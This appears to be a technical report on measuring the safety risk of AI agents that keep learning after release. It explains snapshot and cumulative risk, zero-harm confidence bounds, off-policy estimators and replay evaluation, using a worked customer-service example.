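# Offline and online safety evidence for agents that keep learning

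## What is being measured when an agent keeps learning?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, picks an action and receives some result. For example, a support assistant answers a customer, and a dispatch system sends a driver to a rider. Developers usually train an agent, stop the training, test the agent and release it unchanged. Some agents, however, keep learning after release from the outcomes of their own actions. The agent that people use next month then differs from the one the developer tested, so before release the developer has to judge the risk of an agent that does not exist yet.

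Two kinds of evidence help in judging whether an agent that keeps learning is safe. Offline evaluation estimates risk from data already collected, without running the agent in its environment. Online evaluation estimates risk from data that arrives while the agent acts. Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, and some of the statistics come from medicine.

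Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, contrast the usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", with two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers take 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a model and collect the data for the next update. If requests arrive evenly and each cycle replaces the model for everyone, each version answers roughly 25 to 33 million requests before it is replaced. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching algorithm that updates its estimates from completed matches in real time. Lyft's engineers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems, before the global rollout.

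### Policy, learning rule and snapshot

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions at a given moment. It assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A learning rule is the procedure that turns the agent's history, meaning everything it has done and observed so far, into its next policy. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation as

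πₙ = σ(hₙ)

where hₙ is the history after n steps, σ is the learning rule and πₙ is the policy that results. The agent draws its next action from πₙ, observes what happens, adds both to the history and applies σ again. (In their general version σ may also pick the policy at random, with probabilities that depend on the history.) A snapshot is the agent as it stands at one moment with learning switched off, so that it keeps πₙ however much more it sees.

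The learning rule can stay the same throughout while the policy changes at every step. A developer who releases a learning agent therefore releases both a starting policy and a learning rule, and knowing the starting policy exactly is not enough to predict the policy after a thousand interactions. The later policy also depends on the users and on the agent's own earlier actions, which helped produce the history. The developer does know the range of possible policies. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents the learning rule as a map from each history to a member of a fixed set of simpler agents, so learning cannot produce anything outside that set. For a large neural network the set is enormous, so knowing it may be of little practical help.

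Bowling and Elelimy conclude that a continual learner has no separate training and testing phases: "All past experience is training, and all future experience is testing." This seems right as a description of the agent's life, but it is awkward for the developer, who has to base the decision to release the agent on something measured beforehand.

A deployed agent's harm rate can also rise after learning is switched off, because the world around it changes while its policy stays the same. Behdin and colleagues list four such changes: the agent's actions alter the people it serves, outside conditions drift, the goals set for it change, and situations arise that were absent from training.

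### How long an adaptation lasts

"Learning" covers several mechanisms in present systems. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort them by what changes and how long the change persists:

- A frozen system treats each query on its own. The same input gives the same distribution of outputs for every user at every time.
- A system that learns within a session takes account of earlier turns in the same conversation or task. The effect ends with the session.
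- A storage-based system writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory or an agent's file of notes, and reads from it in later sessions.
- A parameter-based system changes its own parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, in response to experience.

Only the last of these changes the weights. The policy includes whatever the system reads back from its store, so it can change daily while the developer truthfully reports that the model has not changed since release. For a storage-based agent, the learning rule is the procedure for choosing what to store and what to retrieve. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, session-level and memory features are already widely used, while weight changes after deployment are still being researched for general-purpose systems.

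When each user has a separate memory store, one release also becomes as many agents as there are users, each with its own history, and their policies diverge. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that testing the system after every adaptation would be ideal but is infeasible when adaptation is frequent and user-specific. They propose instead running the system through long simulated use before release, suspending its learning at regular intervals to test each snapshot.

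### Snapshot risk and cumulative risk

Snapshot risk is the probability that one snapshot causes harm in an interaction. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one harm over a whole period of use, during which the agent may change. The two can differ greatly even if the agent never changes. If a snapshot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in each interaction, it will cause ten harms on average over ten million interactions, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, which is above 99.99%.

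For a learning agent, one number per interaction replaces the single rate. Write pₜ for the probability of harm at interaction t, given that no harm has happened before it. Then

cumulative risk over N interactions = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

Suppose an agent starts out causing one harm per ten million interactions, and after nine million interactions its learning raises the rate to one per 100,000. The expected number of harms is 0.9 in the first nine million interactions and ten in the next million. A perfect measurement of the released snapshot would have predicted one harm over all ten million.

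In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the same product for frozen language models, where the probability varies because some queries are more dangerous than others. They point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in the test can still appear in use. With a learning agent, the probability also varies because learning changes the model that answers later queries.

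The right quantity to measure depends on how severe the harm is. If a single event would be a catastrophe, the developer needs the cumulative risk. For minor harms that a company can put right, the expected number of failures is more useful, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the number of queries by the estimated failure probability. A harm rate is hard to interpret without a definition of harm, and the same paper repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus any other failure to refuse, and both of these plus gibberish.

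### Offline or online, fixed or learning

The methods for estimating risk from logs come from work on the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the chosen action's outcome. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of internet advertising, where a website can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Similarly, a doctor sees how a patient fares on the treatment given, but not how the patient would have fared on another.

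The main weakness of offline evaluation is the gap between the logging policy, which produced the dataset, and the target policy, whose risk the developer wants to know. The logging policy determined which outcomes the data contains, and the target policy may prefer actions that the logging policy rarely took. A common remedy is to reweight the logged outcomes using importance weights, which compare how likely each policy was to take the logged action. But *contextual* (2018), a paper on software for bandit problems, notes that offline evaluation avoids the adverse effects that online testing can have.

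Online evaluation fills gaps in the offline data, but when an agent explores a harmful action, it exposes real people to that harm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes the difference between online and offline methods in terms of coverage, the degree to which a dataset contains the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. An online agent creates its own coverage by exploring, whereas an offline method is limited to the data that the logging policy collected.

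Dudík and colleagues draw a second, independent distinction between "stationary" policies, whose actions depend only on the current situation, and "nonstationary" ones, whose actions also depend on past rounds. They observe that online learning algorithms always produce nonstationary policies. In the terms used above, an evaluator may be studying a fixed snapshot or a learning rule at work. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

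| | Fixed policy | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | How often would this snapshot cause harm in situations like those in the log? | Given a stream of data like the log, what policies would the learning rule produce, and how much harm would they cause on the way? |
| Online evaluation | How often does this snapshot cause harm in the use it now gets? | How much harm has the agent caused so far, and how risky is the policy it has reached? |

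A website does offline evaluation of a fixed policy when it uses old logs to estimate how a new advertising rule would perform. A laboratory does roughly the same when it runs a frozen language model on stored test prompts. In that case, though, the model writes fresh answers and a grader scores them, so the weak points are the choice of prompts and the quality of the grader. A beta test of a frozen model is online evaluation of a fixed policy. Lyft's experiments with its self-updating algorithm were online evaluation of a learning agent.

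Offline evaluation of a learning agent is the least intuitive of the four, because the agent would have taken different actions from the logging policy, seen different outcomes and therefore learned different things. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) calls evaluation in this setting "frustratingly difficult" and says that running the algorithm on live data would seem to be the only unbiased way, then presents an alternative.

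Most testing before release falls in the left-hand column of the table, while cumulative risk falls in the right-hand column. Evidence about a fixed policy can still inform a judgement about cumulative risk, but only if there is some reason to think the agent's policy will stay close to the one the developer tested as it learns.

### Safety cases and the record with no harm in it

Safety engineers usually set out such reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation, rail and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them in several forms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot perform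 X harmful capability". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

For a learning agent, the claim might be that it will cause harm in fewer than one interaction in a thousand over its first year of use. The evidence might be a test of the released snapshot. All the difficulty is then in the argument, which has to show that a result about one policy also holds for policies that do not exist yet. Lee and colleagues note that in classical engineering the justification largely stabilises after the system passes validation, until the next design change. Each update to a continual learner is something like a design change.

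The simplest evidence a developer can offer is a test in which nothing went wrong. It supports a definite, limited conclusion, and the derivation is short. Suppose each of n independent trials causes harm with the same probability p. The probability of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

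Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. A run of n harm-free trials therefore gives 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, since at any true rate above the bound, a harm-free run would occur less than one time in twenty.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the exact form for small clinical trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the approximation, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. Drug safety specialists still use it for whole trials and for subgroups by age or sex. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns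 that the method can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The figure is an upper bound, and a short test produces a high one whether or not the product is dangerous.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 harm-free prompts, while ruling out one harm per million takes about three million harm-free trials. The public test set AdvBench has 520 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 0.77 times as likely to produce no harm on that many prompts as a model with half that rate, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two.

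Even then, a test with no observed harms gives limited assurance about cumulative risk. After n such trials, the true harm rate could still be as high as 3/n at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the next n interactions would cause three harms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. To be confident at the same level that ten million interactions would cause at most 0.1 harms on average, a developer would need about 300 million trials with no harms.

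Kaur stresses that the derivation also requires the trials to be approximately independent and the test inputs to resemble those of deployment. A hundred rewordings of one prompt are not independent, so they do not count as a hundred trials. The derivation also assumes that p is the same in every trial, which is true for a snapshot of the agent. If the agent learns during or after the test, p can change with each update, and the 3/n bound does not by itself limit the new value.

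### A worked example

An imaginary customer-service agent can take three actions. Action A answers from the help pages, action B issues a credit and action C edits the customer's account. An interaction counts as harmful if it loses the customer money or exposes personal data. The true harm rates are 0.1% for A, 0.5% for B and 2% for C, the same for every customer, and interactions are independent. The developer doesn't know these rates but has a log of 10,000 interactions in which an earlier policy chose A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%.

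| Action | True harm rate | Expected rounds in the log | Expected harms in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| B | 0.5% | 900 | 4.5 |
| C | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| All | 0.155% | 10,000 | 15.5 |

The log's 10,000 rounds are enough to estimate the logging policy's snapshot risk of 0.155% tolerably well, but not enough to estimate the risk of C, which is 2%. If the log contains 100 rounds of C, there is about a 13% chance (0.98^100) that none of them shows a harm. The zero-harm bound for C would then be about 3%. That bound would be correct, since the true rate is below it, but a developer who took the clean record as a sign that C was harmless would be badly wrong.

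Suppose the released agent starts with the logging policy and learns from customer ratings, and that customers like having their accounts edited on the spot. The learning rule then shifts the policy towards C. A snapshot that always chose C would have a risk of 2%, about 13 times that of the logging policy. If the agent followed the logging policy for 5,000 rounds and chose only C for the next 5,000, it would cause about 108 harms in expectation, compared with 15.5 if it had never learned.

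## What can a fixed dataset show about a fixed policy?

Suppose the developer in the worked example wants to know the risk of a policy that always chooses action C (editing the customer's account) before deploying it to customers. The log holds 10,000 interactions, but the earlier policy chose C in only about 100 of them.

Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's risk from another policy's log. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it where running the target policy would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. They divide the methods into those that reweight the logged outcomes and those that fit a model of the environment, and their estimator combines the two.

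### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling multiplies each logged outcome by an importance weight and takes the average:

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

estimated risk = (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the situation in round i, aᵢ is the action taken, and yᵢ is 1 if the round ended in harm and 0 otherwise. π is the target policy and μ is the logging policy. If the logging policy took an action a tenth as often as the target policy would, each logged instance of that action gets a weight of ten. The weights correct for the difference between the two policies, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true risk.

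For the policy that always chooses C, the numerator is 1 when the logged choice is C and 0 otherwise. The logging policy chose C with probability 0.01, so each C round has a weight of 100 and the other 9,900 or so rounds have a weight of zero. Each harm that followed C adds 100/10,000, or one percentage point, to the estimate. With a true risk of 2%, the roughly 100 C rounds contain two such harms on average. A count of rare, independent events has a standard deviation close to the square root of its mean, here about 1.4, so the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

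An estimate with that much error is of little use, because it has about a 40% chance of coming out at 1% or lower. With 100 rounds of C, there is a 13% chance, worked out earlier, that none shows a harm, and the estimated risk is then exactly zero. Bringing the standard error down to 0.2 points would take about 500,000 logged rounds. Running the always-C policy for about 4,900 rounds would give the same precision but would harm about 98 customers.

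A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If the log happened to contain 120 rounds of C with two harms, ordinary importance sampling would still give 2%, while the weighted version would give 2/120, or 1.7%. The weighted version has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and it usually has lower variance.

### Filling in with a model

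The alternative is to fit a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the probability of harm for each action in each situation, and then average its predictions over the actions that the target policy would take:

v̂(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) r̂(x, a)

estimated risk = (1/n) Σ v̂(xᵢ)

If the model gives each action its own harm rate, it estimates C's rate from the same 100 rounds, so the estimate doesn't improve. The model can improve it only by using data from other actions or situations. Suppose the developer's model treats B and C as one kind of action, "changes something", with a single harm rate. It then has 1,000 rounds with 6.5 expected harms, which gives an estimate of 0.65% with a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. This looks precise, but C's true rate of 2% is more than five standard errors away.

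Jiang and Li object to fitted models mainly because nobody can generally measure this kind of bias from the data. They grant that fitted models do well, and often beat the alternatives, when the records describe each situation exactly and every action appears often enough in each one. Rare harmful actions seldom appear often enough to meet the second condition.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's answer and uses the log to correct it:

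estimated risk = (1/n) Σ [ v̂(xᵢ) + wᵢ (yᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The correction compares the outcome of each logged round with the model's prediction. Suppose the pooled model, fitted on a separate log, predicts 0.65 harms in the 100 rounds of C, while the evaluation log contains two. Weighting the excess of 1.35 harms by 100 and dividing by 10,000 adds 1.35 percentage points to the model's 0.65%, which restores the estimate to 2%.

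| Estimate of always choosing C | Result if the log matches its expected counts | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2% | 1.41 points |
| Model that pools B and C | 0.65% | 0.25 points |
| Doubly robust, with the pooled model | 2% | 1.41 points |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect model | 2% | 1.40 points |

So the doubly robust estimator removed the model's bias but kept nearly all the noise of importance sampling. Even a perfect model of harm rates barely helps in this example, because most of the noise comes from which C rounds happen to end in harm, and the rates can't predict that. Jiang and Li's variance formula also implies that a good model removes the variance from the logging policy's random choice of actions, but not the variance from random outcomes. The doubly robust method helps more when outcomes vary widely and the model can predict much of the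 variation, as with sales or travel times. For rare yes-or-no harms, the number of relevant rounds matters far more than the choice of estimator.

The name "doubly robust" comes from cases where the developer must also estimate the logging policy's probabilities, for example because human staff made the choices. With enough data, the doubly robust estimate is then right if either the model or the estimated probabilities are right. A software agent can record its own probabilities, so the main benefit in that case is lower variance.

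### Sequences of actions

So far each interaction has been a single decision. An agent that works through a task in several steps has a weight at every step, and these multiply:

W_t = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_t

Suppose that at each of 20 steps the logging policy picks one of two replies by a coin toss, and the target policy always gives the first. Each step's weight is 2 if the logged reply matches and 0 if it doesn't. A conversation that matches at every step has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, but only one in 1,048,576 conversations does. A log of 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of containing none. If the harm comes at the last step, the estimate will almost certainly be zero, and if it isn't zero, it will be far too high.

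Some of this is avoidable. A harm at step 3 does not depend on what the agent did at step 4, so the step-wise version of importance sampling weights each outcome only by the choices made up to that point:

estimated harm in one conversation = Σ W_t y_t

With step-wise weighting, a harm at step 3 has a weight of 8 instead of a million, though a harm at step 20 is as hard to estimate as before. The sum estimates the probability of harm if a conversation stops at its first harm, and the expected number of harms otherwise. The step-wise estimate still typically has very high variance, which Jiang and Li note can easily grow exponentially with the number of steps.

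Their own contribution was to extend the doubly robust estimator, which Dudík and colleagues had developed for bandits, to sequences. It works backwards from the last step:

D_t = v̂(s_t) + w_t (y_t + D_{t+1} − q̂(s_t, a_t))

Here s_t is the state at step t, q̂ is the model's prediction of total harm from that step onward after the logged action, v̂ is the same prediction averaged over the target policy's actions, and D after the final step is zero. At every step, the model supplies a baseline and the logged data correct it. Jiang and Li report that this estimator was much more accurate than importance sampling on their benchmark problems. They also prove that in certain settings its variance equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance any unbiased estimator can have. In those settings, a developer who wants a more accurate unbiased estimate would need more data, or an assumption about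 the environment strong enough to substitute for it.

### What the log leaves out

Large weights show the developer that the data is thin, but an action that is absent from the log has no weights at all. Suppose the target policy chooses A 90% of the time and a new action D, closing the customer's account, 10% of the time. Every logged round of A has a weight of 0.9/0.9 = 1, and B and C have weights of zero. D contributes nothing, because there are no rounds of D to reweight. Importance sampling therefore gives an average risk estimate of 0.09%, below the logging policy's 0.155%. The true risk could be anything from 0.09%, if D is harmless, to 10.09%, if D always causes harm. A fitted model would give an estimate for D, but only by extrapolating from other actions.

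Steier measures coverage with the concentrability coefficient, which rises as the dataset covers less of what the target policy would encounter. The amount of data needed grows with the coefficient, even for otherwise simple problems. When the coefficient is infinite, as it would be for D, no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions. Steier advises developers to estimate coverage first and, where it is poor, to report a range and delay deployment until they have more data.

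Estimates from a log can also be wrong when the log contains many rounds of an action, because something unrecorded influenced the choice. Suppose the log comes from human staff who edited an account only when they recognised the caller's voice, and nobody recorded whether they did. Their edits caused harm perhaps 0.5% of the time, because they had screened out impostors. An agent that edits the account for every caller would cause harm in 2% of cases. Reweighting and a fitted model would both give estimates near 0.5%, the harm rate in the logged edits. The doubly robust estimator would fail too, because both of its inputs are wrong. A larger log would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate near 0.5%.

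Random assignment removes this problem. If a program chose each action with recorded probabilities that depended only on logged information, no hidden fact could have influenced the choice. A developer who expects to evaluate other policies later therefore has a reason to have today's policy choose at random some of the time and to store the probabilities. But C has a 2% harm rate, so each extra hundred rounds spent exploring it result in two harms on average.

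### From an estimate to a decision

A safety case needs a limit on the risk as well as an estimate. The simplest method is Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independent rounds and a known range b for the weighted outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within

b √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true value. For the always-C policy, b is 100, since one harmful round contributes 100. With 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 136 percentage points. The true risk is therefore somewhere between 0% and 100%, which the developer already knew.

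Better bounds use the observed spread of the data. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of the empirical Bernstein bound, which puts the risk below about 16% when the log contains two harms. An exact calculation on the 100 rounds of C alone gives an upper bound of about 6.2%, but this works only because the weights in the example take two values. All these bounds are valid, but none would support a claim that always choosing C is acceptable.

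Cho and colleagues also adapt a decision rule called high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015. The developer splits the log in two, using one part to choose a promising policy and the other to compute a lower confidence bound on its advantage over the current policy. The developer deploys the new policy if that bound is above zero and otherwise keeps the current one. The equivalent test for harm is whether the upper confidence bound on the *change* in risk is below zero.

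The rule can reject a policy that is safer. In the example, always choosing A would cut the risk from 0.155% to 0.1%, and A is the action with the best coverage. If a log of 10,000 rounds, all reserved for the test, matches its expected counts, the estimated change is −0.055 percentage points. A normal approximation gives a 95% upper bound of about −0.013, so the new policy narrowly passes. The empirical Bernstein bound used above gives about +0.13, so the policy fails. Jiang and Li observe that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. This is reasonable with large samples, but the approximation is weakest when harms are few, which is also when safety evidence is hardest to get. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments with at most 500 observations, up to 44% of the new policies that passed this kind of approximate test broke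 a constraint, against a target of 10%.

The rule also compares a new policy only with the current one, so if the current policy is unacceptable, a new policy that passes may be unacceptable too.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

The developer splits the log because data used to choose a policy can't also test it fairly. Suppose 20 candidate policies each have a true risk of 2%, and the developer has 100 separate rounds for each. The chance that at least one candidate shows no harm is 1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)²⁰, or about 94%. A developer who picks the best-looking candidate will almost always pick one with a clean record and a 2% risk. Jiang and Li therefore require that the target policy not depend on the data used to evaluate it. For the same reason, a developer can't use the ordinary formulas to evaluate an agent fairly on the log it was trained on.

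Splitting the data is wasteful when effects are small, because the policy that looks best on one half often fails on the other through bad luck. The main alternative is a Bonferroni correction, which tests every candidate on all the data but requires stronger evidence for each one as the number of tests grows. With thousands of candidates, few can meet that standard.

Cho and colleagues avoid both by making the choice insensitive to any single record. Their method goes through the following steps:

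1. For each candidate, compute lower bounds on its change in every outcome that must not get worse, and keep the lowest.
2. Add random noise to that figure and to the pass mark, and shortlist the candidate if it still passes. Stop when the shortlist reaches a preset length.
3. Recompute the bounds for the shortlist at a stricter error level, to pay for having used the data once already.
4. Return the shortlisted policy with the best estimated benefit among those whose bounds are all above zero. If there is none, return the current policy.

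The noise limits how much one record can change the shortlist, and therefore how closely the shortlist can fit chance patterns in the dataset. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which uses the same kind of noise to hide individuals' records in published statistics. The correction is small. At the noise setting used in the experiments, an overall error target of 10% requires final bounds with an error rate of about 8%.

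The main test used data from a randomised trial of text-message notifications at a large consumer technology company. Cho and colleagues wanted to raise user retention without increasing messaging costs by more than half, and they had 2,949 candidate policies and a test set of about 13,000 people. They ran each method 300 times on repeated samples from the test set. With 12,000 observations and bounds that hold at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable new policy in 99% of runs, compared with at most 34% for splitting or Bonferroni. None of the policies SNPL returned broke a constraint.

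On synthetic data where the effects were large relative to the noise, SNPL returned a new policy in only 20% of runs with 2,500 candidates, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for the best form of splitting. SNPL suits problems with many candidates and effects that are small relative to the noise, but it adds no information about rare actions. The proof assumes that the logging policy gave every action at least some minimum probability in every situation, and the bounds widen as that minimum falls. It also assumes that earlier actions do not change which situations arise later. Text messages may nearly meet this second assumption, but an agent that shapes its users' habits would violate it.

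### Certifying the data and certifying the policy

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) take a different approach to offline assurance by certifying the examples a policy learns from. They then run the finished policies to test how useful the certificate was. Their main experiments use 15 simulated tasks in which robots move under speed limits or navigate among hazards. Each episode accumulates a cost for its violations and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a budget of 20 or 25. They call a policy safe if its average cost stays within the budget.

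The method first learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, in which a labeller indicates only which clip is safer, and uses it to rank every episode in the dataset. The labeller then judges whether each of 200 randomly drawn episodes went over budget. A statistical test checks whether these labels rule out an unsafe share above 25% in the top-scoring 15% of the dataset. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in that group, and it passes if no more than about four of them are unsafe. The method then tests successively larger selections, stopping at the first failure. A new policy learns to imitate the largest selection that passed. If none passed, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

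The offline certificate covers only the training examples. There is at most a 10% chance that the procedure certifies a selection in which more than 25% of the episodes are unsafe. This limit applies to all runs, including those in which the procedure refuses to certify, so more than 10% of the certificates it issues could be wrong. On the Ant task, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and every certificate was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification alongside the certificate.

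In the main experiments, the policies were safe on 12 of the 15 tasks, but only four tasks received a certificate. One reason is that the test counts an episode with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 as fully unsafe. Overestimating safety is more worrying. On Swimmer, the fallback selection was only 14.5% unsafe, but the policy that imitated it had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even policies that imitated only episodes known to be within budget exceeded it on three of 20 tasks (the original 15 plus five from a second benchmark). An imitator's small errors can lead it into situations that the safe episodes never contained.

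Haroon and Fleming trained five versions of the policy for each of 15 tasks, using different random starting points, or seeds. To certify the 75 policies themselves, they ran each one for 2,000 fresh episodes. All 150,000 episodes took place in a simulator, so nobody was harmed. They then computed an upper confidence bound on each policy's average cost, and on ten of the tasks the bound was within budget for all five versions. This certificate covers the policy's actual behaviour, including any errors it made while imitating, but it applies only to one trained policy on one task. It also requires running that policy, so this report classes it as online evaluation.

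Policies that were safe on average could still exceed their budget in many episodes. Pooled over all tasks, the upper limit on the chance that an episode did so was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated the entire dataset. If a single over-budget episode counts as a harm, 22.4% is the relevant figure, and it is high.

Offline statistics only weakly predicted the behaviour of the 75 policies. Within tasks, the measured cost had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of episodes selected, 0.36 with the fraction of the dataset kept and 0.30 with the selection's true unsafe share, so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation. On one navigation task, two of the five versions exceeded the budget of 25, averaging 59.1 and 27.6, and nothing measured beforehand identified them. The other three averaged between 4.7 and 7.3.

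In a second analysis, Haroon and Fleming found a stronger relationship: across 235 pairs of selections and policies, the unsafe share explained 41% of the variation in cost within tasks. That set included control selections and others that were deliberately varied, so its unsafe shares probably spanned a wider range, which would make their effect easier to see. So cleaning up a badly contaminated dataset seems to help a lot, but among policies that have all been through the same careful selection, the remaining differences in unsafe share are little help in identifying which one is dangerous. Calculating the true unsafe share also requires a label on every episode, whereas the method's users would have 200 labels.

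The same data can also be safe for one learning method and unsafe for another. When Haroon and Fleming relaxed the limit on unsafe episodes to 40%, policies trained by plain imitation stayed within budget on 22 of 24 selections, but a constrained decision transformer did so on only 14. This network takes a desired reward and cost as inputs and tries to reproduce episodes that achieved them. In their explanation, imitation averages over the examples, so the safe majority dominates, while a method that aims for high reward tends to reproduce the risky episodes that earned it. With the limit at 25%, all 36 runs of the transformer were within budget.

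The certificate on the policy does not depend on the learning method, because it measures the finished policy. Like the zero-harm bound, it holds only for a policy that has stopped learning.

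## Can a fixed dataset show how an agent will learn?

If the agent in the worked example keeps learning from customer ratings, the developer has to evaluate the learning rule itself, not only one finished policy.

Machine learning researchers often train a model on 70% of a dataset and test it on the other 30%. Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2016), explain why this does not measure how well an agent learns. A live agent would have gathered a different training set, depending on how it explored. An evaluator therefore has to feed the agent one experience at a time, as the real environment would. A simulator fitted to the dataset can do this, but its errors build up over longer runs. The evaluator can instead feed the agent real rows from the dataset.

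### How replay works

Lihong Li and three colleagues at Yahoo analysed this alternative, called replay, in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. It has five steps:

1. Start the learner with an empty history.
2. Show it the situation from the next row of the log and ask which action it would take.
3. If its choice matches the logged action, reveal the outcome, count it and let the learner update.
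4. If the choice differs, discard the row and leave the learner as it was.
5. Stop after T matches and average the outcomes counted.

The method requires independent rows from an unchanging source and a logging policy that chose among the K actions uniformly at random. The logged action then matches the learner's choice with probability 1/K, whatever the learner picks. Whether a row is kept therefore does not depend on its situation or on how well the learner's choice would turn out, so the kept rows are a fair sample of what the learner would have met live.

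Li and colleagues prove that every possible history of T steps has the same probability under replay as in live use, if the log is long enough to supply T matches. The result therefore applies to harms as well as average reward. A developer could replay the learner on many separate stretches of log, and the share of runs with at least one harm would estimate its cumulative risk over T steps.

Replay evaluation takes many runs because a single run can be badly wrong even though the method is unbiased. Li and colleagues give the example of a learner whose random first situation determines, with equal probability, whether it always picks an action with reward 1 or always picks one with reward 0. Its expected average reward is 0.5, but every run averages 0 or 1, however long the log. A single run could be just as misleading for an agent that becomes dangerous only after certain early experiences.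 The zero-harm bound counts each whole run as one observation, so ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence would take 299 replays without harm.

### The comparison with live results

Li and colleagues tested replay on Yahoo's front page, where a program chose which of about 20 news articles to feature. For some visitors it chose at random, which produced a log of about 40 million events over ten days in November 2009. They first used the log to evaluate a live system's choices, taken from a record of its featured articles that was updated every five minutes. The click rates from replay were very close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day overall.

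Li and colleagues compared replay with live results for three learning algorithms, each serving at least two million page views a day. Editors sometimes forced an article onto the live page, so the absolute click rates weren't comparable. Li and colleagues instead divided each algorithm's replayed rate by its live rate and checked whether these ratios moved together from day to day. If the editors' rules affected two algorithms equally, we would expect a line fitted to their daily ratios to have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.019 for two simple algorithms over 16 days, and 1.113 for one of these and a more personalised algorithm over 18 days.

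This is good evidence that replay can rank learning algorithms, but a safety case needs an absolute harm rate. In addition, the live algorithms learned from visitors who saw random articles, not from the results of their own choices, so the comparison left out the feedback that makes a learning agent hard to evaluate.

### How little of the log survives

With 20 articles, replay discards about 95% of the log. With K articles, it needs KT rows on average for T steps of learning. Li and colleagues suggest that this can be a problem when there are many actions or data is expensive.

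The log in the worked example is harder to use because the earlier policy chose A 90% of the time. Suppose a learner would choose A for half its customers and C for the other half. Simple matching would keep 90% of the first group's rows but only 1% of the second's, so the learner would get very little data on customers whose accounts it would choose to edit. Rejection sampling corrects this by discarding some of the matches as well as the mismatches. If the evaluator keeps every match on C, one in nine on B and one in 90 on A, every row has the same 1% chance of being kept.

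The 10,000 rows then yield about 100 steps of learning. A replay of 100 steps would end long before the agent's switch to C at round 5,000. The replay would have about an 86% chance of showing no harm, although the agent would cause about 108 harms over its 10,000 rounds. For a learner that settled on C immediately, the replay would also last only about 100 steps, because the log has only about 100 rows of C.

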